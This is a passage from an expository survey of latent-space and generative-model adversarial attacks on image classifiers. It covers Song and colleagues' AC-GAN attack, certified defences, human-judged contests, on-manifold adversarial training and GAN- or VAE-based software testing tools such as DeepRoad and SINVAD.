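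Song and colleagues replaced the real-or-fake output with a Wasserstein critic and kept the class output as an auxiliary classifier c. They trained this model on all available images, including the test images, arguing that an attacker can collect a lot of data. The classifiers under attack learned only from the training images.

In 2016, the requested class was not a reliable label for generated ImageNet images. Odena and colleagues trained 100 AC-GANs, each on ten ImageNet classes. Inception, a standard image classifier, assigned the requested class to 10.1% of the generated images, compared with 81% of real training images at the same resolution. Song and colleagues used much simpler datasets: MNIST digits, SVHN house numbers, and CelebA's 202,599 photographs of celebrities, which they sorted into female and male. They chose these tasks because people would find the labels less ambiguous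 than those of other common datasets.

*Twin Auxiliary Classifiers GAN* (2019) credits Shu and colleagues with showing that an AC-GAN produces too few images near the boundary between classes. If the class term has a large weight, training pushes the generator towards images that are easy to classify. The requested label is then more reliable, but the generator produces fewer of the boundary inputs that testers look for.

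### A loss with three terms

The basic attack is targeted, meaning that it looks for an image that people assign to a source class but the classifier assigns to a chosen target class. It keeps the generator fixed and changes z to reduce a loss, which is the sum of three terms, with the second weighted by λ<sub>1</sub> and the third by λ<sub>2</sub>.

The first term is small when the classifier under attack is confident in the target class:

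$$\mathcal L_0=-\log f\big(y_{\text{target}}\mid g(z,y_{\text{source}})\big).$$

The second keeps z near a random starting vector z<sup>0</sup>:

$$\mathcal L_1=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\max\{|z_i-z_i^0|-\varepsilon,\,0\}.$$

Here m is the number of latent coordinates. With ε at 0.1, a coordinate that moves by 0.08 adds nothing to the penalty, and one that moves by 0.3 adds 0.2/m. The penalty discourages larger moves but does not forbid them. Song and colleagues included it because without it the search might arrive at the same image for a class every time.

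The third term is small when the auxiliary classifier still recognises the source class:

$$\mathcal L_2=-\log c\big(y_{\text{source}}\mid g(z,y_{\text{source}})\big).$$

This term is an automatic stand-in for the oracle. It helps only if the two classifiers make different mistakes, as Song and colleagues hypothesize they do. Wang and colleagues point out that an image may look unrealistic to people even when the auxiliary classifier assigns it the intended class.

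The search runs as follows:

1. Draw a random vector z<sup>0</sup> and set z to it.
2. Take between 100 and 500 gradient steps on z to reduce the loss.
3. Decode z. If the classifier predicts the target class, return the image.
4. Otherwise, draw a new z<sup>0</sup> and start again.

Computing the gradient requires white-box access. For an untargeted attack, the first term rewards confidence in whichever wrong class is currently the most likely.

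Song and colleagues set λ<sub>2</sub> to 0 in every MNIST experiment, which switched off the third term, and to 100 on SVHN and CelebA. The MNIST search therefore did not check that the image kept its class. The labels depended on the generator and on the small distance from z<sup>0</sup>.

A second variant adds a little noise to the generated image:

$$g(z,\tau,y)=g(z,y)+\varepsilon_{\text{attack}}\tanh(\tau).$$

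The program adjusts τ, which has one value for each value in the image, together with z. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, the noise changes no pixel by more than ε<sub>attack</sub>, which was 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 elsewhere. This variant includes the older attacks as a special case. If the generator just looks up test image number z, and a very large λ<sub>1</sub> prevents the search from switching to another image, only the noise can change, and the objective is then similar to that of FGSM or PGD.

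Song and colleagues argue that the attack works because small changes to many latent coordinates add up to a large change in the classifier's score, as Goodfellow and colleagues had argued for pixels. Their explanation assumes an ideal generator that always produces images of the requested class.

### What the human judges did

Real generators are not ideal, so Song and colleagues asked crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label the images. Workers saw ten images at a time, with a button for each class and an "N/A" button for images that did not look legitimate or fitted no class. Five workers judged each image, and the majority vote set its label. As a control, the same procedure on real MNIST digits gave the known label 99.6% of the time.

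The generated images were harder to label than that control suggests. All five workers agreed on only about half of them, though the share varied by dataset. Some of the disagreement may come from carelessness, but an image needed only three votes to count as a success, so it could succeed even if it confused two of the five workers.

The search tries new starting vectors until it finds an image that the classifier labels differently from the requested class, and it returns only such images. In the results that follow, a success rate of 85% therefore means that people saw the requested class in 85% of the returned images. The rate measures label preservation and does not count the starting vectors that the program discarded.

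### Two defences with certificates

The first targets were two networks with certified defences. A certified defence calculates a limit on the damage that any attack of a given kind could do. Adversarial training gives no such guarantee, since a better attack may find more damaging images than those used in training.

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, start from the margin, meaning the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one. The classifier is wrong when the margin is positive. If no pixel can change by more than ε, the margin M obeys

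$$M(\tilde x)\leq M(x)+\varepsilon\max_{x'\in B_\varepsilon(x)}\lVert\nabla M(x')\rVert_1 ,$$

where B<sub>ε</sub>(x) contains all the images within reach. In words, the margin can rise by at most ε times the sum of its slopes, ignoring their signs, at the steepest point within reach. For a linear classifier the slopes are the same everywhere and the bound is exact. In a network with one hidden layer they depend on which neurons are active, and there are far too many combinations to check. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore compute a somewhat larger number with semidefinite programming, a type of optimisation that a computer can solve reliably. If every margin is still negative with this larger number, no change within ε can alter the prediction.

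They also added the bound to the training loss, so that training made it smaller. Their MNIST network had an error rate of 4.2% on unaltered test images, and its error rate was guaranteed to be at most 35% under any attack that changes each pixel by up to 0.1.

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, found a way to handle deeper networks. Their networks use ReLU neurons, which output 0 for a negative input and pass a positive one on unchanged. If a neuron's input can range from −1 to 3, the graph of its output is a bent line. Wong and Kolter replace that line with the triangle formed by joining its two ends. At an input of 0, the true output is 0, but the triangle allows any value from 0 to 0.75.

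After this replacement at every neuron, the set of possible final scores is larger than the real one but has a simpler, convex shape. If the correct class has the highest score everywhere in the larger set, it also does everywhere in the real one. A single backward pass through a slightly modified network bounds the worst case. On MNIST, Wong and Kolter guaranteed an error rate below 5.8% at the same limit of 0.1.

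### Against the certified networks

Song and colleagues made 1,000 untargeted images per digit for each network, without added noise. The three right-hand columns give the percentage of images in which people saw the requested digit.

| Certified network | Maximum error within 0.1 | All digits | Digit 1 | Other digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan and colleagues | 35.0% | 86.6% | 48.3% | 80.8% to 96.8% |
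| Wong and Kolter | 5.8% | 88.8% | 57.3% | 81.4% to 96.3% |

The attack was much less successful for the digit 1 than the overall figures suggest. People rejected about half of the images meant to show a 1 for the first network and more than two in five for the second. The digit 7 had the next lowest success rates, at 80.8% and 81.4%. A 1 is usually a single stroke, so perhaps most changes large enough to alter the prediction also turn it into another digit or make it unrecognisable, though the experiment does not test this.

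Song and colleagues say that their results did not break the certificates. A certificate covers images within 0.1 of a given image, and the generated digits are new images that need not lie near any image in the dataset. A certificate also guarantees only that the prediction stays the same within that distance, and Wong and Kolter note that a network can pass their check on an image and still predict the wrong class. A generated 5 that the network classifies as a 6 could therefore have a valid certificate that the network also classifies every image within 0.1 of it as a 6.

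The 5.8% and the 88.8% are shares of different sets of images, so subtracting one from the other doesn't measure how much worse the new attack is. The certified rate of 5.8% is a share of given images, most of which resist any attack within the limit, while the 88.8% is a share of images that the search selected because the network's answer differed from the requested class. A long enough search will find such images for any classifier that makes some mistakes on generated digits.

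A larger ε would also let an ordinary attack such as PGD defeat both networks, but the images would look worse. Song and colleagues raised ε to 0.31 for the first network and 0.2 for the second, and PGD succeeded 86.0% and 83.5% of the time. They then paired each adversarial image with a real one and asked people which was synthetic.

| Network under attack | PGD image identified | Generated image identified |
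|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan and colleagues | 92.9% | 76.8% |
| Wong and Kolter | 87.6% | 78.2% |

People picked out the generated digits more than three times in four, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The noisy digits were even easier to spot. The generated digits kept their class much more often than people mistook them for real ones. Fazlija and colleagues list this experiment among several human evaluations that they consider too weak statistically to establish how noticeable an attack is.

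### Adversarially trained networks and transfer

For the targeted attack, Song and colleagues made 100 images for every pair of source and target classes. All three classifiers were adversarially trained, and the MNIST classifier was Mądry and colleagues' own network.

| Dataset | Accuracy on ordinary images | PGD success | Generated images, no noise | Generated images, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
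| MNIST | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SVHN | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CelebA | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The PGD column is only a check that the networks resist small changes. Those attacks were untargeted, and their success rate is calculated over all the images attacked. The noise raised the rate by 7.4 points on SVHN, lowered it by 4.4 points on CelebA and made almost no difference on MNIST.

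Song and colleagues then took the MNIST images that had passed the human vote and gave them to other classifiers. These are the accuracies:

| Classifier | Ordinary digits | Generated, no noise | Generated, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry network, adversarially trained (the target) | 98.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Same architecture, ordinary training | 99.5% | 95.1% | 78.3% |
| ResNet, ordinary training | 99.3% | 92.7% | 73.8% |
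| ResNet, adversarially trained | 99.4% | 93.7% | 84.9% |
| Raghunathan and colleagues | 95.8% | 77.1% | 78.1% |
| Wong and Kolter | 98.2% | 84.3% | 63.0% |

Without noise, three of the other networks classified more than 92% of these images correctly. This suggests that the search mostly found weaknesses specific to the network it was attacking, rather than digits that are hard to classify in general. It also supports the human labels, since several independently trained classifiers mostly agree with them. The two certified networks did worse. Adding noise made the attack transfer better to every network except that of Raghunathan and colleagues. An attacker without access to the target's weights could expect some success, but at much lower rates than in the white-box setting.

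### Robustness since 2018

These networks are now dated, but their basic defence, adversarial training, is still in use. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that the competitive models on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, rely on it. In *TaFD*, Xie, He and Fang (2026) write that adversarial training rarely helps against other kinds of change. They trained classifiers on a mixture of pixel noise, colour shifts, geometric distortions and changes within a generative model, then tested them on the same mixture. Their own method did best, and with a ResNet-34 its average accuracy under attack was 53.6% on CIFAR-10, 28.8% on CIFAR-100 and 14.4% on Tiny-ImageNet.

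Attacks have also improved. In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested four adversarially trained ImageNet networks of an older design, which averaged 83.2% accuracy on unaltered images. Earlier diffusion-based attacks reduced this to between 43.9% and 16.5%. The strongest version of the new attack, which steers each image towards the class that the network ranks second, reduced it to 5.5%. Chen and colleagues warn that this steering can introduce features of the second class, so some of the counted errors may be images whose true class has changed.

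People usually notice the changes made by unrestricted attacks. Fazlija and colleagues showed images from six of these attacks, three based on colour and three on diffusion, to a total of 346 participants, and none of the six attacks went unnoticed.

### Which network made the mistake?

When the classifier's answer differs from the requested class, either the classifier is wrong or the generator has drawn something else. Song and colleagues argue in an appendix that the classifier is the more likely culprit. Their argument begins with a random matrix W that turns m inputs into n outputs. If its entries are independent and no larger than K in size, then with probability at least 1 − δ

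$$\frac1n\max_{\lVert\Delta x\rVert_\infty\leq\varepsilon}\lVert W\Delta x\rVert_1\leq4\varepsilon K\sqrt{\frac{m\,(m\log2+\log\frac1\delta)}{n}}+\varepsilon Km .$$

The left side is the largest average change per output when no input moves by more than ε. The bound on the right grows with the number of inputs and shrinks with the number of outputs. A generator has few inputs (the latent coordinates) and many outputs (the pixels), whereas a classifier has many inputs and few outputs. Song and colleagues conclude that the generator should be more stable. If a small move in latent space changes the prediction, a classifier error is therefore more likely than a change in the image's true class.

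The argument needs several strong assumptions. It treats both networks as approximately linear around each input and their slopes as independent, bounded random numbers. Training makes the slopes depend on one another; neighbouring pixels in a stroke, for example, tend to change together. Song and colleagues say they have not proved the step from matrices to real networks.

The bound also does not establish the conclusion. For a hypothetical generator with 100 latent numbers and 784 pixels, and a classifier with 784 inputs and 10 outputs, setting K to 1, ε to 0.1 and δ to 1% gives a bound of about 11 for the generator and 161 for the classifier. The generator's bound is much lower, as the argument requires, but a limit of 11 on the average change per pixel is uninformative because brightness runs only from 0 to 1. Comparing two upper bounds also does not show which network actually changes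 more. And an image can change class with very little average change per pixel, as when a short stroke closes the lower curve of a 5, making it a 6.

Even a perfectly stable generator would keep any mistake it made at z<sup>0</sup>. How much this matters depends on how often the generator and the classifier each err. Suppose a generator makes 10,000 images at random and draws the wrong class in 100 of them. The classifier mislabels 50 of the correctly drawn images and labels the 100 wrongly drawn ones as what they actually show. Its label then differs from the intended class for 150 images, but only 50 of these, or a third, are true failures of the classifier.

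| Generator errors | Classifier errors | Disagreements | Share that are true failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 150 | 33% |
| 10 | 50 | 60 | 83% |
| 10 | 5 | 15 | 33% |

In the first row, the generator is right 99% of the time, but most of the apparent failures are its errors, not the classifier's. Reducing the generator's errors to 10 raises the classifier's share of the apparent failures to 83%. If the classifier then improves as well, as in the last row, its share falls back to a third. The more accurate the classifier, the more accurate the generator must be for their disagreements to reliably indicate classifier errors.

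A guided search can raise or lower these shares because it looks for disagreement instead of sampling at random. It can produce disagreement by exploiting a weakness in the classifier or by turning the image into another class. Dunn and colleagues observed both effects. Their attack adjusts the weights of a conditional GAN, rather than a latent vector, and rewards the generator for images that the classifier gets wrong. In early trials, nearly all the images soon fooled the classifier, but they looked noticeably unrealistic, and Dunn and colleagues worried that their correct labels might have changed. The two training goals pushed the generator in almost opposite directions. The team reduced the problem by starting from a GAN that already drew good digits and applying the attack reward at only some of the training steps.

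They then compared the tuned GAN with an ordinary one by attacking a network certified by Wong and Kolter's method. A misclassified image counts as a true failure only if people see the intended digit in it. With the ordinary GAN, people saw the intended digit in 66% of misclassified images from untargeted attacks and 58% from targeted ones. With the tuned GAN, the figure was 80% for both. The share also depends on the classifier under attack, and was 90% for untargeted attacks on one with no special defence. Later measurements on software testing tools found lower rates of label preservation.

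## 2018 to 2021: contests with human judges and training on latent-space attacks

Song and colleagues labeled their images by a majority vote of crowd workers. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest with a stricter rule. Defenders submit a program that labels a picture "bird" or "bicycle" or abstains, and attackers submit any picture. An attack succeeds only if all the human judges agree on the class and the program confidently gives the other one.

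### The bird-or-bicycle contest

Attackers get the defender's code and trained weights. *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) suggests that attackers could photograph birds, render them in 3D, combine pictures or produce new ones with a generative model.

A program that always abstained would never make a mistake. To rule this out, the organisers planned to test each entry on a private set of ordinary bird and bicycle pictures. The entry could abstain on at most 20% of them and had to label the other 80% correctly. It could abstain freely on any other picture, including every attack.

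Half of the prize pool would go to the first defence that remained unbroken for 90 days, and smaller prizes would go to attackers who broke one. A single confident mistake on an image was enough to break a defence. In the 2017 contest that Kurakin and colleagues describe, the best defences labelled more than 90% of all the attack images correctly, but one confident mistake among the remaining images would have eliminated them under these rules.

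### What unanimous judges leave out

At least three judges examine each picture, and the organisers reject it if any judge is unsure. Each judge must answer "definitely yes" for one class and "definitely no" for the other, and must be confident that no other judge will disagree. The bird or bicycle has to fill at least half of the picture, with no part hidden or cut off. Photorealistic renderings count, but toys and drawings do not.

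Requiring judges to be unanimous removes most disputed labels. If 60% of people would call a blurred picture a bird, a majority of five randomly chosen judges would call it a bird 68% of the time, but three judges would all agree on that label only 22% of the time. An attacker who submitted five similar pictures would still have a 70% chance of getting at least one accepted, and the rules allowed ten submissions a day. Brown and colleagues therefore let defenders appeal to a review board.

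Because of the same rule, the contest can show that a classifier makes serious mistakes on clear pictures, but not how it handles unclear or meaningless ones. A bicycle half hidden behind a parked van would not qualify, although a self-driving car has to recognise it. The rule also excludes most boundary inputs, because people disagree about them. The contest does not penalise a classifier for confidently calling random static a bird, so the fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues would not break a defence.

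### The warm-up and the contest's fate

Before opening the contest, the organisers ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks. One rotated and shifted each picture, trying every position on a grid. The other two, SPSA and the boundary attack, changed pixels within a distance limit. SPSA estimates the gradient from the classifier's scores, while the boundary attack moves along the border between the two classes using only the predicted labels.

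Brown and colleagues showed that a trivial defence could stop both pixel attacks. It added a little random noise to the input and rounded the output scores to 0 or 1. The noise kept shifting the border the boundary attack was following, and the rounded scores gave SPSA no gradient to estimate. The defence would not have worked against an attacker who knew about it, so the organisers wanted a second phase in which attackers could respond to each defence.

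The project's repository, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, lists the warm-up results as accuracies at 80% coverage, where coverage is the share of pictures on which the classifier answers.

| Entry | Ordinary pictures | Rotations and shifts | SPSA | Boundary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline ResNet, trained on the contest's pictures | 98.8% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Baseline ResNet, trained on ImageNet | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
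| TRADESv2, January 2019 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| LLR_ADV_TRAIN, December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last entry came from Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato, who had helped devise the SPSA attack. Their classifier solved the warm-up under its scoring rules with a perfect result against three known attacks, but that result does not show how it would do against new ones.

TRADESv2 used a form of adversarial training introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). When its developers ran the boundary attack on a classifier trained this way, the altered bicycles had visible features of birds. The contest's judges might well have rejected those pictures as ambiguous. As a classifier improves, more of the images near its decision boundary may be impossible for people to label too.

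There is no record that the second phase ever opened. The repository's front page still describes the organisers as verifying Qin and Uesato's entry and "preparing to launch" the full contest. The repository's entry in the Good First Issue directory, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, dates the last change to September 2020. The 90-day prize therefore seems never to have been offered, and the contest produced no evidence about how defences fare against unrestricted attacks.

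### The price of abstaining

Several researchers have studied the downsides of the caution that the contest rewarded. *Playing it Safe* (2019) trains a classifier with an extra "abstain" class. Its loss is the error on ordinary images plus a weighted error on perturbed ones. For perturbed images, either the true class or "abstain" counts as correct.

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proved that a classifier allowed to abstain can make few errors even on arbitrary test inputs, while rarely abstaining on ordinary data. The algorithm takes labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled test examples, which an attacker with full knowledge of the system may have chosen. It needs the test batch before selecting a classifier, and the guarantee covers families of classifiers with bounded VC dimension, a measure of a family's flexibility.

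A classifier that abstains more often usually refuses more good inputs too. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) describes a classifier with an adjustable threshold. Tightening it prevents more wrong answers on adversarial inputs but also produces more "don't know" answers on natural ones. In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021), Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti proved that, for a two-class problem, robustness trades off against ordinary performance whatever the rule for abstaining, and they observed the same trade-off on MNIST. The contest's 80% rule limited refusals only on ordinary pictures, so a classifier could have won while refusing every unusual photograph of a bird.

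### The 2021 competition on ImageNet

A later competition, with quite different rules, did reach its final round. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021) gave contestants 5,000 photographs to alter for each of three stages. The contestants had no access to the networks they were attacking.

In the first two stages a program scored the entries:

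$$S=100\cdot \mathrm{ASR}\cdot\sqrt{1-\frac{\min(\mathrm{FID},200)}{200}}\cdot\sqrt{1-2(d-0.2)}.$$

ASR is the share of images that the target networks misclassified. FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, measures how much the altered images, as a group, differ from the originals. The last factor uses LPIPS, which compares two images by the features that a trained network extracts from them. The LPIPS distance, d, is limited to between 0.2 and 0.7, and the whole score is zero when d is 0.7. The organisers added this factor to stop people submitting unrelated pictures from the web, but it also penalises images that a generator makes from scratch.

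People scored the final stage. Five annotators compared each altered image with its original and voted on whether the meaning had changed. Five also rated its quality on a five-level scale, from nearly identical to barely recognisable. Each image that fooled the network then earned

$$S_s\times\frac{S_q}{5},$$

where S<sub>s</sub> is 1 if the majority thought the meaning unchanged and 0 otherwise, and S<sub>q</sub> is the average quality rating. The published scale gives the best images a 1 and the worst a 5, but the formula rewards high numbers, so the organisers must have reversed it.

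The winning team scored 2,210 out of 5,000. Its successful attacks averaged 2.85 out of 5 for quality, with any image whose meaning had changed counted as zero. The fourth-placed team fooled the network with 95.48% of its images but scored only 1,816, so attacks with a high success rate could still lose much of the images' quality or meaning.

None of the top five teams used a generative model to make its images. The winners looked for the smallest pixel change that would work, trying limits from 4 to 64 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. They stopped when a separate group of networks gave the true class a probability below 1%. The second-placed team mainly changed the fine detail of each picture, which people are less sensitive to. The fourth-placed team tried many kinds of attack and chose norm-bounded noise because it got a higher machine score. Despite its name, the competition favoured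 small changes, and its results provide little evidence about latent-space attacks.

Chen and colleagues counted 3,007 submissions from around one hundred teams. The winners' later paper, *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022), reports 1,559 teams, which may include teams that registered but never submitted.

### Training on latent-space attacks

Defenders can also run latent-space attacks themselves and train the classifier on the results. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, call the images that such attacks should find on-manifold adversarial examples. By their definition, an altered version x̃ of an image with label y is one if

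$$f(\tilde x)\neq y\quad\text{but}\quad p(y\mid\tilde x)>p(y'\mid\tilde x)\ \text{for every other class }y'.$$

Here p is the true probability of each class given the image. The definition therefore requires label preservation, though less strictly than Brown and colleagues' judges did. An image that is 51% likely to be a "5" and 49% likely to be a "6" still counts as a "5".

No one knows these probabilities for real images. Stutz and colleagues instead trained a separate VAE-GAN for each class, which is a VAE with a GAN's discriminator added to make its images sharper. Training on latent-space attacks then repeats four steps:

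1. Encode a training image with the model for its class, giving a latent vector z.
2. Use the gradient to find a change ζ, with no coordinate larger than η, that raises the classifier's loss.
3. Decode z + ζ into a new image.
4. Adjust the classifier's weights w to give that image the original label.

As a formula, the procedure is

$$\min_w\sum_n\max_{\lVert\zeta\rVert_\infty\leq\eta}\mathcal L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z_n+\zeta);w),y_n\big).$$

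This is Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training with the perturbation moved from the pixels to the latent vector.

Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, tried training on latent-space attacks with more varied images. They trained StyleGAN, a GAN that produces detailed images, on 69,480 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes. For each photograph, they found the latent vector that reproduced it most closely, and they used the reproductions as a new dataset. The generator can make every one of these images, so they all lie exactly on the manifold it learned. The labels are less certain because each reproduction inherits the label of its photograph.

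Their own method, dual manifold adversarial training, adds the loss from a pixel attack to the loss from a latent attack. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) made the same comparison on CIFAR-10 with a generator that only approximates the data.

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy, no attack | Under pixel PGD | Under latent PGD |
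|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues' reproductions | Ordinary | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| | Pixel attacks | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |
| | Latent attacks | 78.1% | 0.3% | 27.5% |
| | Both | 78.0% | 37.9% | 20.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (Xiao and colleagues) | Ordinary | 91.8% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| | Pixel attacks | 80.7% | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| | Latent attacks | 78.9% | 3.2% | 26.7% |
| | Both | 79.2% | 49.8% | 28.5% |

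In both studies, each kind of training protected mainly against its own kind of attack, and training on both gave much of the protection of each. The combination also helped against some attacks not used in training. For example, when an attack added artificial fog to Lin and colleagues' images, accuracy was 31.8% with both kinds of training and 19.8% with training on pixel attacks alone. Even with the best defences in the table, the network misclassified most images under a latent attack.

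Latent training raised accuracy on unaltered images by 3.4 points in the study that used the reproductions and lowered it by 12.9 points in the one that used CIFAR-10.

### Are errors on the manifold ordinary errors?

Stutz and colleagues argue that an on-manifold adversarial example is a generalisation error, meaning a mistake on new data of the kind the classifier was trained for. Unlike an image altered with pixel noise, an image on the manifold could appear in a test set. If they are right, more training data should make latent attacks less successful, and training on these attacks should improve accuracy on ordinary images.

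To test this, they built a dataset called FONTS from the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, which a program shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. Because the program generates every image, the dataset's manifold is known exactly. They trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. The success rate of latent attacks fell as the test error fell, while the success rate of pixel attacks barely changed. The results on handwritten digits were much the same. Training on latent attacks also improved accuracy on FONTS, especially when there were few training images.

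The two kinds of attack found different images. On FONTS, the point on the manifold closest to a pixel attack's image was almost always the original image, so the attack had moved almost straight off the manifold. Xiao and colleagues dispute the inference that leaving the manifold is the easiest way to fool a classifier. On CIFAR-10, they restricted pixel changes of a fixed size to 500 directions. Accuracy fell to 12% with the directions in which the training images vary most, and to 22% with those in which they vary least. But a straight line along a high-variance direction can still leave a curved manifold, so this is only indirect evidence about on-manifold errors.

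The claim is more convincing for individual images than for error rates. In Xiao and colleagues' MNIST experiment, an ordinary classifier was right on 98.8% of test digits, but a latent attack found errors near most of them, reducing accuracy to 10.7%. Each may be an ordinary error in the sense that the image could occur, but a low test error does not mean that such errors are hard to find. Some may not be errors at all, since the labels came from the generator and could be wrong.

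### When the learned manifold is wrong

The argument depends on the generator producing realistic images of the right class. If the model for "5" produces a "6", training teaches the classifier to label a 6 as a 5. If it produces something meaningless, the classifier learns to label images that will never occur in use. Training also does not help the classifier with kinds of image that the generator never produces.

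Stutz and colleagues' results fit this account. The gain in accuracy was still significant on handwritten digits, but it shrank on pictures of clothing and on CelebA faces, which their VAE-GANs reproduced less well. Most of the adversarial faces did not look very realistic. The loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 may have the same cause. However, Xiao and colleagues also used a different network, generator and limit on the latent change from Lin and colleagues, so comparing the two studies does not isolate that cause.

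Lin and colleagues also tested their classifiers on the original photographs, which the generator cannot reproduce exactly. Accuracy was 67.2% after ordinary training and 73.9% after training on latent attacks, which suggests that the benefit can extend beyond the learned manifold. But all of these classifiers were trained on the generator's reproductions. The comparison does not include a classifier trained on the photographs themselves, the kind a developer would normally use.

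A generator may be unnecessary where people already know which changes are harmless. Stutz and colleagues instead searched for the small shifts, rotations and other geometric changes that most disrupted the classifier's predictions, and trained it on images changed in those ways. This restored the gain in accuracy on both digits and clothing, and worked better than applying the same kinds of change at random.

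## 2020: generative models in software testing

Software testers turned to latent space because their existing methods worked poorly on images. Search-based testing, a standard technique for ordinary programs, scores candidate inputs with a fitness function and repeatedly modifies the best ones. With images, the search soon leaves the data manifold, and nobody can write a rule that keeps it there. Kang and colleagues call this the semantic manifold problem. Earlier testers had avoided it by making only harmless changes to labelled seeds.

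### DeepRoad's snow and rain

*DeepRoad* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2018) still starts from seeds but uses a GAN to change them far more. It turns sunny road scenes into snowy or rainy ones and checks whether a network that steers a car from camera images still chooses about the same steering angle. This is metamorphic testing, in which the tester does not know the correct output but knows how it should respond to a certain change of input. For example, one can check a sine program against the rule sin(−x) = −sin(x) without knowing the correct value of either side. An earlier tool, DeepTest, applied the same idea with simple image filters, but it drew rain as lines over the picture and could not produce snow.

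DeepRoad uses UNIT, an image-translation system with a shared latent space and a separate encoder and generator for each kind of weather. To add snow, DeepRoad encodes a sunny image with the sunny encoder and decodes the result with the snow generator. Training does not require pictures of the same road in both conditions. Zhang and colleagues used sunny footage released by Udacity and 1,000 frames each of heavy snow and hard rain from YouTube. They counted the frames on which the steering angle changed by more than a set amount.

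| Steering network | Snow, over 10° | Snow, over 40° | Rain, over 10° | Rain, over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 11,635 | 10,239 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | 4,839 | 653 | 710 | 71 |
| Rwightman | 334 | 14 | 656 | 0 |

The number of frames flagged for Autumn hardly depends on the threshold, so its steering changed drastically on most of them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn does worse because it has no memory of earlier frames. Autumn also computes the apparent motion in its input images before it steers, and converting each frame separately may disturb that motion in ways that real snow would not. Zhang and colleagues judged the realism of the converted images by looking at examples.

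DeepRoad uses a latent space to generate one snowy version of each frame. It does not search that space, so the version may or may not be difficult for the network.

### Searching for a chosen level of surprise

Kang and colleagues added the search with SINVAD (Search-based Input space Navigation using Variational Autoencoders), which varies the latent vector of a VAE and scores each decoded image. The simplest form of the score depends on surprise adequacy, which Kim, Feldt and Yoo introduced in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (2018).

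Surprise adequacy compares the activity that an input causes inside the network with the activity that the training images caused. The outputs of the neurons in a chosen layer form the input's activation trace, a(x). The likelihood-based version, LSA, places a small bell curve K on the trace of every training image x<sub>i</sub> and averages the curves to estimate how common a trace is:

$$\hat f(x)=\frac1{|T|}\sum_{x_i\in T}K_H\big(a(x)-a(x_i)\big),\qquad \mathrm{LSA}(x)=-\log\hat f(x).$$

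T is the training set, and H sets the width of the curves. A familiar input lies where many curves overlap, so its density is high and its LSA is low. *MetaSel* (2025) still uses surprise adequacy in its experiments. It also describes another version, based on the Euclidean distance between traces, that favours inputs near decision boundaries. The calculations can be slow, but Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, cut the time by up to 97% with a faster implementation. They also reproduced part of the original results on MNIST.

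According to the survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a good test input should be "sufficiently but not overly surprising". SINVAD accordingly aims for a target level t and tries to reduce the fitness |LSA − t|:

1. Draw 400 latent numbers from the standard normal distribution.
2. Add a random number from the same distribution to one of them.
3. Decode the vector, run the image through the network and compute |LSA − t|.
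4. Keep the change if the result has fallen, undo it otherwise, and move on to the next latent number.

If the target LSA is 20 and the current image has an LSA of 35, the fitness is 15. The search keeps a change that gives an LSA of 28, because the fitness falls to 8, and rejects one that gives an LSA of 41, because the fitness rises to 21.

The same search on raw pixels came just as close to the target but produced static. LSA therefore does not distinguish digits from static, and the digit-like appearance of the latent search's images comes from the VAE. When Kang and colleagues projected the activation traces onto two dimensions, the latent search's images lay closer to the training digits and the static lay around the edges. When they blended pairs of digits, averaging the pixels superimposed one digit on the other, while averaging the latent vectors gave fairly plausible intermediate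 shapes.

This search starts from a random vector, so the resulting image has no expected label, and someone has to identify the digit.

### Images near a decision boundary

To find boundary inputs, Kang and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, an evolutionary search that also recombines the best latent vectors. It starts with noisy copies of the encoding of a test image i<sub>0</sub> and minimises

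$$f(i)=\begin{cases}\infty & \text{if } N(i)=N(i_0)\\ \lVert E(i)-E(i_0)\rVert & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where N gives the network's predicted class and E is the VAE's encoder. The result is an image that the network classifies differently from the seed and whose encoding is as close to the seed's as the search can get.

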